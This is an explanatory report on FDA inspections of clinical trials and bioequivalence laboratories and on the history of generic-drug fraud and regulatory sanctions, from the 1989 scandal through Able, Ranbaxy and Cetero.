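The drug center sends the inspector the trial plan and background material, and may include a sampling plan. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter from older instructions for these visits, explains that a sampling plan generally sets the minimum number of patients' records to review for a high probability of detecting any problems at the clinic. If 4 of a clinic's 40 patient records contain invented visits, an inspector who reviews 10 at random has about a 70 percent chance of picking at least one of the 4, and reviewing 20 raises the chance to about 95 percent. These figures assume that the inspector would recognize an invented visit,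 which may be harder than picking a record that contains one.

In the inspections that Coquia (2023) describes in *Clinical Investigator Site Inspections*, the inspector first interviews the clinical investigator about how the clinic recruited its patients and what went wrong during the trial. The inspector then tours the examination rooms and the drug store. Most of the work after that is reading consent forms, visit worksheets, laboratory reports and doctors' progress notes, and checking the records of how much of the drug arrived and who received it.

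The inspector's main task is source data verification, which means comparing the clinic's original data with the data submitted to FDA. This covers the primary endpoint (the main measurement used to judge the drug), adverse events, protocol deviations and laboratory results. An inspector who checked the patient described earlier would find the miscopied blood pressure, which was 162 in the chart and 152 in every later file.

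For adverse events, the inspector also has to work from the site's records to the submission, as in a factory audit. A progress note might mention that a patient fainted and spent a night in hospital, even though the clinic never filled in an adverse event form.

Submitted data can match a clinic's records even when a study has serious faults. Anantha (2024), in *Clinical Investigator Inspection Readiness*, describes a depression trial in which the person scoring patients' symptoms was not supposed to know their safety results, because side effects can reveal who is taking the drug. At one clinic, the rater had seen patients' blood pressure, heart rate and temperature and performed a physical examination. The submitted scores might have matched the clinic's records, but FDA had significant concerns about their reliability because a rater who guesses the treatment may score patients more generously.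 In another case Anantha describes, children received about ten times the maximum daily dose. The investigator confirmed that they had suffered no adverse events and blamed the sponsor for not supplying an electronic dose calculator. FDA sent warning letters in both cases.

The inspection team can raise problems during the visit. The Office of Scientific Investigations passes potentially significant findings to the drug's reviewers before the visit ends, and may inspect more clinics or the sponsor, or ask the sponsor for more information. Afterwards, the inspector writes a report and proposes one of the three standard classifications. The office decides the final classification after considering the evidence and the clinic's reply.

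### Ratings entered after the infusion

Alfaro's training case concerns a late-stage trial of a drug given by intravenous infusion over three hours. Neither the patients nor the doctors were supposed to know who was getting the drug. The primary endpoint was the change in patients' scores on a rating scale. A doctor examined each patient and scored ten aspects of their condition from 0 to 6. The doctor had to do this before the infusion and enter the scores in an electronic device during the examination. If the device broke down, the clinic could record them on paper.

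The inspector compared the infusion records with the time stamps on the device where the examining doctor entered ratings. Two infusions ran from 9:30 to 12:30 and from 9:40 to 12:40, but the doctor began entering the ratings at 12:45 and 12:52. The device had not malfunctioned, and there was no paper record. The doctor said the examinations had taken place before the infusions, but had no documents to prove it. According to the clinical investigator, the doctor had entered the ratings from memory.

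Alfaro questions whether anyone could do that reliably. For two patients, the doctor would have had to remember twenty scores for at least three hours.

The inspector also found that the examining doctor had entered some patients' ratings under another doctor's username and password, so the device's records named the wrong person. The examining doctor was not supposed to have access to patients' adverse events or laboratory results. If the other doctor's account gave access to that information, the examining doctor could have seen clues to who was receiving the drug, though the shared password doesn't prove that this happened.

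Assuming the clocks were right, the time stamps proved that the doctor entered the scores late. They could not show when the doctor examined the patients. At least three explanations fit the records:

- The doctor examined the patients on time and remembered the scores correctly.
- The doctor examined them on time but misremembered some scores.
- The doctor examined them after the infusion, so the scores described patients who had already received the treatment.

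The time stamps alone could not even rule out that the doctor invented the scores, though Alfaro does not allege this.

Memory errors unrelated to the treatment would add noise and make a real benefit harder to detect, but would not systematically favour the drug. Late examinations could bias the result if the drug had an immediate effect. A doctor who had learned which patients were receiving the drug could also bias the result.

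The submitted scores could have been accurate, so comparing the numbers alone would have missed the problem. The doubt arose only when the inspector compared the device's time stamps with a separate record of the infusion times.

### Recomputing the result without the doubtful data

FDA classified the inspection as "voluntary action indicated", the middle category. The Office of Scientific Investigations recommended a sensitivity analysis, in which statisticians recompute a result under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. Here, they would leave out the doubtful data.

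Suppose inspectors of the 600-patient trial above find late ratings throughout the clinic where the drug did best. With that clinic included, the drug's advantage is 2.6 points. If patients' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.5, so the benefit is statistically significant. Without the clinic's 60 patients, the advantage falls to 2.0 points and the interval just includes zero, so the sponsor's evidence would depend on ratings that nobody can verify.

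If the drug's advantage at the other clinics had instead been 3 points, leaving out the doubtful clinic would reduce the overall advantage from 3.5 points to 3.0. The interval would run from about 1 to 5, so it would still exclude zero. Reviewers could reasonably accept that the drug worked without establishing when the doctor examined the patients.

This makes the analysis useful when the records are not enough to establish what happened. FDA can avoid both trusting the ratings completely and rejecting a whole trial because of one clinic. But losing statistical significance does not show that the excluded data were false, since a smaller trial is less precise even if all its records are accurate. The analysis also removes only data that someone already doubts. If doctors at clinics FDA did not visit had also entered scores late, their ratings would remain in the calculation.

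### Inspecting sponsors and contractors

Besides checking data at a clinic, an inspector can visit the sponsor's office to learn whether the company would have noticed if the clinic's data were unsound. The sponsor must monitor its trial, usually by sending monitors to the clinics or reviewing records remotely. Under FDA's *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (2021), inspectors read the monitoring plan and the monitors' reports and check whether the visits took place on time. They also check whether the monitors compared original records with the forms sent to the sponsor, and whether they did so for every patient or only a sample. After finding ratings like those in Alfaro's case, an inspector could ask the sponsor why its monitors hadn't noticed the times.

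If a clinic breaks the rules, the sponsor must promptly make it comply or remove it from the trial. Inspectors obtain a list of the clinics the sponsor removed, with the reasons, and check that the sponsor told FDA.

Inspectors also follow the data from its first recording to the study report. They may ask for a diagram of this route and check where the servers are, who could open or change the files, and whether files remained editable after a transfer. They establish who requested and who authorized each change in a sample of corrections. They may also compare the line-by-line patient data in the application with the electronic records that clinics entered directly. Helpdesk tickets about a faulty system may explain strange data or lead inspectors to a programming error that caused patients to receive the wrong dose.

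Many sponsors have an internal quality department that audits their trials. FDA policy is that inspectors on routine visits confirm that these audits took place but don't ask to read the reports unless the center directs them to. A company that expected FDA to read its audits might write less candid ones, but the policy also means that inspectors may have to rediscover problems the company already knows about.

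A drug sponsor can transfer its duties to a contract research organization, but only in writing, and any duty the agreement doesn't mention stays with the sponsor. A contractor that fails in the duties it accepted is subject to the same regulatory action as a sponsor. Inspectors read these agreements to determine who was responsible for what, and check that the sponsor supervised the work.

### Checking how laboratories analysed blood samples

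In a bioequivalence study, the clinic that treats the volunteers and the laboratory that analyses their blood may be at different sites, and FDA has separate instructions for inspecting each.

FDA (2018) allows about a week for a routine clinic inspection, even if staff add more studies beforehand. It does not expect inspectors to check every record. They look at how the clinic assigned and stored the products, kept reserve samples and handled the blood. They usually arrive unannounced in the United States but give notice abroad. Any notice should omit the names of the drug, study and sponsor, which makes it harder for the clinic to tidy the relevant files beforehand.

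At the laboratory, inspectors following FDA (2018) first compare the number of samples the clinic shipped with the numbers the laboratory received and analysed. They also check freezer temperatures and how often staff thawed the samples, because a drug can break down in storage. They then examine the measurements, which an analyst can alter in several ways without inventing any.

Laboratory analysts can change a measured concentration by reintegration, which means redrawing the boundaries of a peak on a chromatogram. This can be legitimate if the software drew the boundaries badly, but it can also turn a failed run into a passing one. Laboratories put quality-control samples of known concentration among the volunteers' samples, and about two-thirds of these controls must measure within 15 percent of their known concentration for the run to count. Suppose a control sample contains 100 units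 but measures 82, and so fails. The analyst redraws the peak, gets 86, and the sample passes. If the run was one passing control short, that change makes every volunteer's result in the run acceptable. Inspectors therefore check whether reintegrating control samples affected whether a run was accepted, and whether the laboratory had clear, objective criteria for reintegration.

Repeat measurements raise a similar problem. A volunteer's successive blood samples might measure 40, 55, 12 and 48 units, and the laboratory might suspect that the 12 was an error. Analysing that sample again could be sensible, but if the laboratory repeats only the values that make the generic look different from the original, it can bias the study towards success. Inspectors check who asked for the repeat, whether the laboratory investigated the odd value, and whether the report includes both results and a reason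 for choosing one.

Inspectors also look for missing work. They should check that the study report lists rejected runs with the reasons for rejecting them, and that the laboratory reported all its validation experiments, including failures. FDA tells inspectors to document whether the laboratory informed the sponsor of every failed bioequivalence study. If the sponsor asked for changes to the final report, inspectors collect the correspondence so that the drug center can judge whether the changes affected the conclusions.

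The laboratory should have kept its computers' audit trails switched on while it analysed the samples. Inspectors review the trails for unexplained changes and check who could alter or delete data. Common findings in FDA's 2024 figures included unjustified rejection of data from analytical runs, poor validation of methods and inadequate record-keeping.

### How many inspections FDA carries out

FDA gave final classifications to 1,076 bioresearch monitoring inspections in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. Of these, 57 percent were inspections of clinical investigators. The total includes inspections from earlier years that FDA classified that year and excludes those it had not yet classified.

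Inspections fell sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic, when FDA paused routine surveillance visits. According to *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, FDA conducted about 650 inspections in fiscal 2021 and more than 1,000 in both fiscal 2024 and the part of fiscal 2025 the analysis covered. Bioequivalence inspections have recovered less fully. FDA classified 208 in 2020, 25 in 2021, and 137 in 2024. It partly filled the gap with remote assessments of bioequivalence work, which peaked at 90 in 2022 and fell to 48 in 2024. It also completed 35 remote assessments of clinical investigators in 2021, but none in 2024.

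Other FDA counts differ. Alfaro says the programme carries out more than 1,500 inspections a year, and FDA's *BIMO Inspection Metrics* warns that the agency's figures can vary with the criteria and methods used to compile them. Only some of these inspections support decisions on new medicines. The branch that handles clinical inspections for new drug and biological product applications had about 420 in fiscal 2023. Of these, 82 percent were of clinical investigators, 13 percent of contract research organizations and 5 percent of sponsors.

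## The generic-drug fraud of 1989 and the sanctions that followed

In the late 1980s, investigators found that several American generic-drug makers had bribed FDA staff, falsified data, or both. The scandal led FDA to require reserve samples and adopt the Application Integrity Policy. In 1992 Congress passed a law barring offenders from the industry.

### Mylan's complaint and the bribes

The affair began with a dispute about the speed of approvals. James Ritz, a retired investigator, explained in an oral history for FDA (2001) that the first company to win approval for a generic version of a drug took most of the generic market, and later entrants could only gradually reduce its share. Even a month's lead could be worth a great deal of money.

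In 1987 Mylan Laboratories of Pittsburgh, frustrated that it was not getting approvals, hired a private investigator. The investigator searched the trash of Charles Chang, who worked in FDA's generic drug division, and found evidence that Chang had accepted furniture and a free trip from Mylan's competitor American Therapeutics (Associated Press, *Generic Drug Industry Still Facing Fallout Of Probe*, 1992).

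FDA had been slow to act. In a retrospective by Lachman Consultants, FDA's former contact for the congressional inquiry recalls that the agency would not investigate complaints of favouritism without proof. Ritz told FDA interviewers that the complainants got tired of waiting and went to Congress. Ritz also said the agency had glossed over similar signs of trouble in the same division around 1980.

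The House oversight subcommittee chaired by John Dingell of Michigan opened its inquiry in July 1988. It referred the criminal allegations to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FDA's parent department. The inspector general worked with federal prosecutors in Baltimore.

A bribe could move a company's application up the queue. Supervisors could give an application to a fast reviewer or a slow one, and a reviewer who held several competing applications could examine one lightly and another exhaustively. According to Lachman Consultants, one FDA employee also sold companies' confidential formulas to other firms. But Ritz described a visitor who left an envelope containing $20,000 on the desk of a reviewer, who was shaken and reported it right away.

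The opportunity for corruption remained after the corrupt staff were removed. When auditors returned in 1991 for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Approval Process*, they found that supervisors still chose which reviewer got each application, and that reviewers' backlogs ranged from 5 to 53 applications. In one case, five firms' applications to copy the same drug arrived on the same day, and a supervisor gave all five to one reviewer, against FDA policy. The department's health service replied that FDA had introduced random assignment in June 1992.

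### From bribery to false data

Every company that had paid FDA employees had also submitted fraudulent material, according to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), although bribes could in principle have been used just to speed up honest applications.

FDA learned this by comparing applications with factory records. In April and May 1989 it began special inspections of 12 generic firms, and inspectors took copies of at least three applications to each visit. *Superpharm Bio Sample Switch Alleged*, a report of a September 1989 hearing in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, describes their findings. At Par Pharmaceutical, an inspector obtained a school composition book marked "off-the-record", in which staff had noted unauthorized reworking of products and the false recreation of a batch record. Staff also kept some laboratory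 results on scrap paper and added them to the official record later, which gave them a chance to leave out failures. At Vitarine Pharmaceuticals, a junior employee's research notebook confirmed that the firm's batch records were false.

Some of the discrepancies could be found just by comparing quantities or dates. Par's records for one muscle relaxant described a test batch of 50,000 tablets, but its stock records showed enough raw material for only 25,000. Halsey Drug's records showed that one batch was produced before its ingredients were delivered.

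Only two of the 12 firms, Able Laboratories and Zenith, were found free of significant problems. The Los Angeles Times article *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems* reported that both had minimal production and sales, so they were hardly typical of the industry.

### Testing the brand against itself

Vitarine wanted to sell a generic version of Dyazide, SmithKline's blood-pressure capsule, which was difficult to copy. The company needed a bioequivalence study comparing its capsule with Dyazide.

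In an honest study, the sponsor sends a contract laboratory both its generic and the brand-name drug, and volunteers take them at different times. Vitarine filled its own capsule shells with the brand-name drug, Dyazide, so the volunteers took Dyazide both times, even though the laboratory labelled one product "test" and the other "reference".

Suppose Dyazide delivers an average of 100 units of drug to the blood and Vitarine's own capsule would deliver 70. An honest study would give a ratio of about 0.70. After the substitution, both products would deliver about 100 units, so the ratio would be close to 1.00.

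The laboratory's part of this study could be faultless. Real volunteers gave real blood, the instruments worked, and 100 divided by 100 is 1. An inspector who traced the ratio back to the chromatograms would find that every number matched an original record, and might find no hidden failures either. The fraud lies in the claim that the "test" product was Vitarine's. The study compares Dyazide with Dyazide, so it is no evidence at all about the capsule that pharmacies will sell. (A reader of an AI developer's safety results has the same reason to ask whether the tested model is the released one.)

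Vitarine told FDA that it had substituted brand products in five studies. Only the Dyazide copy had reached the market. Its executives portrayed the firm as the victim of former employees, including research chief Steven Colton. A court later sentenced Colton to 27 months in prison for making false statements and substituting six brand drugs, one more than the firm had reported, according to Pink Sheet's *Bolar, Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted*.

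### Bolar and the 1982 letter

Bolar Pharmaceutical, one of the largest generic firms, was the only other company selling a copy of Dyazide. The first documented suspicion about Bolar's samples concerned a different drug and arose seven years before FDA learned of it.

In 1982 Bolar hired PharmaKinetics Laboratories of Baltimore to test its version of Mellaril, a psychiatric drug. After looking at four batches of tablets, the laboratory refused to test them and wrote to Bolar that it believed they were Mellaril itself. Bolar then supplied tablets that looked legitimate, PharmaKinetics tested them, and FDA approved the drug. FDA discovered the letter only during its 1989 investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*. An agency spokesman said the product on sale was genuine.

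The laboratory's staff did well to notice, but they told the client, not the regulator. Congressional investigators later called it regrettable that PharmaKinetics had given Bolar another chance.

The evidence about Bolar's Dyazide copy was at first less clear. In June 1989, memos written at PharmaKinetics described the contents of a Bolar test sample as "darker yellow" than other Bolar samples, though paler than Dyazide. Bolar denied disguising Dyazide as its own product, according to Pink Sheet's *SmithKline Attacks Generic Substitution for Dyazide*.

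In March 1991 Bolar pleaded guilty to 20 counts of fraud and agreed to pay a $10 million fine. That June, a former PharmaKinetics executive admitted letting two Bolar executives switch samples at the laboratory just before FDA investigators visited in June 1989. The samples were capsules that could have revealed that Bolar had deceived FDA about what the volunteers took.

### Par's switch during an inspection

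On July 6, 1989, an FDA inspector at Par asked for tablets left over from the bioequivalence study of its copy of Maxzide, another blood-pressure drug. Par's co-founder R. K. Patel supplied tablets from a current production batch instead. Another Par official saw the switch, and the company told FDA about it on July 21.

Patel's motive is less certain. Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch* reports two theories. Dingell suspected that the original study had used disguised Maxzide, as at Vitarine. FDA thought the switch might have been meant to hide a missing ingredient, sodium bicarbonate. Either way, the inspector had asked for the right evidence but depended on the company to provide it.

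### Who was guilty, and how far it spread

By October 1992, prosecutors had won convictions against eight businesses and 29 people, five of whom were FDA employees. The table lists these businesses and three others that had come under suspicion but had not been convicted by then. Its middle column gives what FDA or Congress reported, which was not always the crime charged.

| Firm | What FDA or Congress reported | Position by October 1992 |
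|---|---|---|
| American Therapeutics | Payments to FDA staff, false statements in applications | Convicted |
| Bolar | Brand drug tested as its own | Convicted |
| Vitarine | Brand drugs tested as its own, false batch records | Convicted |
| Par and its subsidiary Quad | Payments to FDA chemists, false records, the Maxzide sample switch at Par | Both convicted |
| PharmaKinetics | Sample switch at the laboratory | Convicted |
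| Chelsea Laboratories | Batch records rewritten before submission | Convicted |
| Superpharm | Brand drug's dissolution results submitted as its own | Convicted |
| Interpharm | False statements in three applications | Not convicted; said in 1990 that it knew of no investigation |
| Halsey | False statements in several applications | Not convicted; congressional staff had suggested a criminal referral |
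| Pharmaceutical Basics | Questions about one bioequivalence study | Not convicted, though an official admitted bribing Chang |

American Therapeutics was also suspected of substituting samples after inspectors found another company's logo on capsules from one of its studies. Its lawyer said the firm had run short of empty capsules for a research batch and used some marked for Squibb, a client. The firm's conviction for other conduct doesn't show that this explanation was false.

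The total kept rising after 1992. Lachman Consultants counts 22 companies and 70 individuals convicted, more than $50 million in fines and hundreds of withdrawn applications. Ritz recalled about 35 firms and 140 prosecutions of individuals, but counted some people more than once and included later cases against brand-name companies.

The drugs seem to have been better than the firms' records suggested. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No ‘Poison Pills’*, FDA found signs of fraud or serious manufacturing flaws at no fewer than seven of the top 20 generic firms, but its commissioner told Congress that the 30 leading generic drugs, which made up 76 percent of the market, were safe. FDA could say this only because it had gone back and tested the products.

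The fraud also hurt honest competitors. Geneva Pharmaceuticals applied in March 1989 to sell a generic copy of Dyazide and waited two years and four months for approval. FDA demanded extra studies, partly because of what Bolar and Vitarine had done, according to Citeline's *Geneva Pharmaceuticals Has First Legitimate AB-Rated Generic Dyazide*.

### Reserve samples

FDA responded to substitution by requiring that someone other than the sponsor keep some of the tested product. It issued an interim rule in November 1990 and the final rule, *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples*, in April 1993.

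Under the rule, the sponsor ships the laboratory enough of both products for the study and the reserve. The laboratory randomly chooses which units to give the volunteers and which to keep, and stores the reserve in the sponsor's original containers. The random choice matters because a sponsor that packed the reserve separately could send disguised brand capsules for the volunteers and its real generic for the reserve.

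The laboratory must keep the reserve samples for at least five years after approval. Some companies wanted to store the samples themselves, but FDA refused because a sponsor could alter or replace them before an inspector arrived.

FDA chemists can then check what the laboratory received. A generic drug usually contains different inactive ingredients, such as binders, fillers or lubricants, from the brand-name drug. If Vitarine's reserve capsules had contained Dyazide's inactive ingredients, the substitution would have been obvious. Companies objected that many samples would expire, but FDA replied that chemists could still tell two formulas apart after that.

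The rule works less well if the laboratory is dishonest too. Bolar's executives switched samples at PharmaKinetics with inside help, so storing the capsules there did not protect them. FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024) also says that inspectors frequently find reserve samples missing, in many cases because the laboratory has sent them back to the sponsor.

The required quantity was originally enough to repeat all the product's release tests five times. FDA now generally accepts 30 single-dose units of each product, or three multi-dose units, according to RAPS's *FDA reduces number of samples to retain for BA/BE testing*.

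### The Application Integrity Policy

A reserve sample can expose one false study, but FDA also needed a way to deal with a company whose other applications it no longer trusted. In most cases where FDA had found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it later found them in others from the same firm.

The 1991 policy, now known as the Application Integrity Policy, works roughly as follows:

1. FDA finds a pattern of wrongful conduct that raises a significant question about the reliability of a firm's data. It does not have to prove intent or wait for a conviction, and a pattern of careless errors on important points can be enough.
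2. FDA decides which applications are in doubt and generally suspends scientific review of them. It ordinarily tells the firm.
3. FDA carries out a validity assessment, an investigation of whether the data in those applications are reliable.
4. The firm brings in outside consultants to look for every wrongful act, and FDA receives their reports at the same time as the firm does. The firm also removes anyone who may have been involved from authority over FDA matters, and its most senior executive signs a corrective plan.
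5. FDA inspects the firm again, looking for positive evidence that its data are now reliable.
6. If FDA finds that fraud has made an application unreliable, it ordinarily refuses approval or moves to withdraw it. The firm can't repair the application by swapping in new data. It has to file a new one, identify what was false in the old one, and have a senior executive certify the replacement. FDA may also ask for product recalls and new bioequivalence studies.
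7. If the data hold up, FDA tells the firm and normal review resumes.

The number of applications FDA suspends depends on who was responsible for the misconduct. If one employee acted alone and could have affected only two applications, FDA may suspend only those. If the misconduct may have been wider, FDA can stop reviewing everything the firm has submitted. Critics of the proposal complained that this amounted to debarment, which Congress had not yet authorized. FDA answered that it was only delaying its review and that the firm could still win approval. That is legally true, but a delay can make a generic company lose the advantage of being first.

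The policy allows exceptions, so reviewers can keep working on an important new treatment, such as an AIDS drug, while others check the data. It does not legally require a firm to hire consultants or write a plan, but suspended applications put pressure on the firm to do both. FDA later used the policy against the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy.

One objection to the policy was that a firm that discovers its own fraud has little reason to disclose it if FDA is unlikely to find it, because disclosure may stop the review of the firm's other products. FDA agreed that incentives for voluntary disclosure were important but declined to address them in this policy.

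### Debarment

Congress gave FDA the missing power in May 1992 with the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*. FDA must now bar a company from submitting generic-drug applications for one to ten years if it is convicted of a federal felony connected with developing a generic drug or getting it approved. A second offence within ten years of the first debarment makes the ban permanent.

The Act is harsher on individuals. Anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with a drug's development, approval or regulation is permanently barred from working in any capacity for a company with an approved or pending drug application. FDA can shorten the ban for a person who substantially helps investigators. It can also bar senior managers for up to five years if they knew of a colleague's crime and failed to report it.

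Other provisions fill gaps that the scandal had exposed:

- FDA must withdraw a generic approval that a company obtained through bribery, fraud or a material false statement.
- It can refuse to approve a firm's generic drugs for up to 18 months during a criminal investigation, if it finds bribery or a pattern of knowing false statements and the data or the approval process are in doubt.
- It can seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation from an individual and $1 million from a company.
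- It can pay an informant up to half of a resulting penalty, with a limit of $250,000.

The Act required FDA to debar companies only for convictions after it became law. Bolar had pleaded guilty in 1991, so FDA could choose whether to debar it. The Wikipedia article *Generic Drug Enforcement Act* reports that FDA debarred no generic companies in the law's first 15 years. Debarment therefore looks like a remote threat for companies, though it may still have deterred some.

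### When the outside audit missed the fraud

The company-commissioned audit was the most doubtful part of the remedy, and FDA had evidence of its weakness before adopting the final policy. American Therapeutics had hired an independent consultant to review its applications. FDA checked the first four reviews and found that the consultant had missed false information or discrepancies in all four applications. Dingell's staff reported this at a hearing on December 19, 1990, which Pink Sheet covered.

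FDA had taken the first four reviews rather than a random sample, so the result doesn't give an error rate for the rest. Still, a competent audit would be unlikely to produce that result. Even if each review had only a 50 percent chance of being sound, independently of the others, all four would fail about 6 percent of the time.

American Therapeutics had repeatedly said it was cooperating and disclosing everything. Paul Vogel, who led FDA's compliance work on generic drugs, disagreed and told the firm's lawyer that the firm should shut down until the matter was resolved. Two days before the hearing, the firm sent FDA the conclusions of all its audits. The next day it agreed to stop distributing its products briefly while FDA read them.

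Vogel described a more general problem with auditing at Par, which had recently completed an audit covering 95 percent of its products. He warned that an auditor who reads only the files may be "confirming that false records corroborate each other". If someone has rewritten a batch record and altered the inventory card to match, comparing the two will not reveal the falsification. Vogel urged Par's auditors to interview the people named in the records, but some of those people refused to talk. Dingell said that at least 40 employees of Par and Quad had hired criminal lawyers.

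Company audits sometimes found fraud. Chelsea reviewed about 200 applications and reported to FDA that it had found rewritten records in at least 11 applications beyond the nine FDA already planned to withdraw. Chelsea argued that the products were nevertheless safe, effective and bioequivalent. It stopped distributing them but refused to recall those already sold.

When FDA consulted on the policy, one commenter warned it not to depend on consultants' reviews, citing a case in which a consultant had failed to uncover false statements. FDA replied that it would not accept a consultant's findings without investigating further itself. It kept the audits because its own resources were limited and a consultant might find the problems sooner. The 1992 Act allows somewhat more reliance on outsiders by letting a debarred company seeking early reinstatement support its case with audits by independent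 experts acceptable to FDA.

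## Later frauds: Able Laboratories, Ranbaxy and contract laboratories

In 1989 Able Laboratories of New Jersey was one of only two companies where FDA's special inspections of generic-drug makers found no significant problems. In 2005 it recalled all its products, 3,184 batches, after FDA inspectors found unreported failing results on its computers.

### Able's passing printouts and failing files

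FDA had carried out seven preapproval inspections of Able without finding any falsification, according to McDowall. The inspectors had mostly read printouts. Then someone in Able's quality-control laboratory told the local FDA office about the falsification, and inspectors arrived the next day. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Recalls, Resignations, and Suspended Manufacturing Plague Able Labs* reports that Able said an internal investigation had found the problem. There may well have been such an investigation, but FDA's inspectors were already on site when Able announced it.

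The FDA inspected Able Laboratories from May 2 to July 1, 2005. Its list of findings (FDA, 2005) shows Able's original results alongside the ones the company reported.

| Product and test | Original result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Atenolol, a heart drug: share of one tablet that dissolved (at least 85 percent required) | 30.9 percent | 102.8 percent |
| Nitroglycerin, for angina: strength | 75.8 percent | 101.5 percent |
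| Propoxyphene with acetaminophen, a painkiller: propoxyphene in one sample of the mixed powder | 238.5 percent | 103.2 percent |
| Atropine with diphenoxylate, for diarrhoea: atropine left after 21 months (80 to 120 percent required) | 78.4 percent | 90.4 percent |
| Slow-release methylphenidate, for attention deficit: share released in the first hour | 48.9 percent | 43.4 percent |

The methylphenidate figure went down because a slow-release tablet can also fail by releasing its drug too fast.

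To produce the passing results, analysts and supervisors substituted vials, changed the settings the computer used to process the results, and cut and pasted the headings of chromatograms so that the injections seemed to be in sequence. For one batch of the painkiller, an analyst kept changing the recorded weight of a sample until the calculated strength rose from 89.9 percent to 95.9 percent. A lower weight gives a higher strength because the calculation divides the amount of drug found by the weight of powder tested. If the analyst had weighed out 500 milligrams of powder, for example, entering 468.7 milligrams instead would turn 89.9 percent into 95.9 percent without any change to the chromatogram.

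Able's printouts agreed with its applications, but the failures were in the electronic files. *Able Laboratories Fraud Case* (McDowall, 2025) explains that inspectors could follow the changes because Able's software had an audit trail that staff could not switch off. Able's own quality unit had never reviewed the audit trail.

Able also used the false results in March 2004, when it asked FDA to let it stop testing whether the powder for its painkiller was evenly mixed. It submitted passing results but left out failures from 12 batches, including the reading of 238.5 percent. FDA agreed that September. A reading that high might have come from a badly taken sample, but Able never investigated, so nobody could rule out that some tablets contained more than twice the intended dose.

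By August 2007 six members of Able's quality-control department had pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Their plea agreements described a "secret project", directed from the top of the company, to forge laboratory notebooks and win FDA approvals, according to Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007). FDA's *Shashikant Shah* (2012), an order that barred Able's former head of quality from the industry for five years, describes one application that relied on forged entries, for lithium tablets that FDA approved in April 2003. The charges in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Dilip Patel* date the conspiracy from about 1999, so it lasted about six years.

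FDA's instructions were at least not entirely to blame for the missed fraud. Under the programme in force at the time (FDA, 2003), inspectors already had to make sure data were authentic and accurate. But a laboratory that controls its printouts can make them match whatever results it reports. After the Able case, inspectors went to the computer files first, and FDA began to cite laboratories for failing to review their audit trails.

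Able hoped to return its products to market by having new management and an independent consultant check the old development data. FDA refused and said the quickest way to do so was to resubmit the applications with new data, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Rejects Able Labs' Plan To Return Products To Market*. Able was bankrupt by October 2005.

### Ranbaxy: eight years from a tip to a guilty plea

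Dinesh Thakur managed research information at Ranbaxy, a large Indian generic-drug maker. In 2004 his supervisor asked him to check the data behind the company's drug applications worldwide. By Thakur's account, the review found that staff had invented data, or taken them from other products, in applications to dozens of countries. He resigned in 2005 and contacted FDA that August. In a statement quoted by Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013), he said the company had known of the problems and failed to correct them.

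FDA then had to confirm the allegations at factories in India, and the case moved slowly. In 2008 it barred about 30 Ranbaxy drugs from the United States because of manufacturing deficiencies. In 2009 it accused the company of falsifying data and test results in drug applications, according to Business Standard, and used its Application Integrity Policy to stop reviewing drugs made at the Paonta Sahib plant in northern India. FDA applied the policy only to that plant, so Ranbaxy could still win approvals for drugs made elsewhere. In November 2011 Ranbaxy won a very valuable approval for the first generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor.

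In 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including making false statements to FDA and distributing adulterated drugs from two Indian plants, Paonta Sahib and Dewas, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, the largest drug-safety settlement with a generic manufacturer at the time, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Thakur received about $49 million of the settlement for bringing a whistleblower lawsuit. The court unsealed the suit only on the day of the plea, Eban reported in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* (2013).

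Some of Ranbaxy's false statements concerned the dates of stability tests. The company reported testing stored drugs at intervals of several months, but it did some of the tests on the same day or within a few days of each other. Suppose a drug loses 2 percent of its original strength every three months. A laboratory that tests it at 3, 6 and 9 months should measure 98, 96 and 94 percent of the original strength. If the laboratory does all three tests in one week, it will get about the same figure each time, and the drug will look stable even if every measurement is genuine.

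The plea came almost eight years after Thakur first wrote to FDA. Some of the delay is understandable, since prosecutors needed proof of crimes. But FDA needed only doubt about the data to suspend its reviews, and it still took more than three years, even with an insider describing what to look for.

### Cetero: one laboratory, about 100 drugs

Able and Ranbaxy falsified data about their own products. A contract laboratory tests products for many sponsors, using the same chemists, instruments and freezers, and a sponsor may not know that its results are unsound.

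Cetero Research analysed blood samples in Houston for companies worldwide. FDA's Patrick Stone had inspected the laboratory for years and noticed that its records were unusually clean. Other laboratories produced piles of paper on failed runs and adjustments, while Cetero's files showed few errors and often had gaps. Stone's team might still have missed the misconduct without Cashton Briscoe, who operated one of the instruments. Their accounts appear in *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, published in Scientific American.

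Cetero paid its chemists by the number of runs they completed. Chemists often have to abort and repeat a run because the control samples fail. Briscoe suspected colleagues of saving time by using good control readings from one run in another. In April 2009 Briscoe complained to the company through a lawyer. In June Briscoe called FDA but didn't come to the meeting. Cetero told FDA about the allegations two days later. Cetero Research (2011) says that it discovered the problem and reported it voluntarily.

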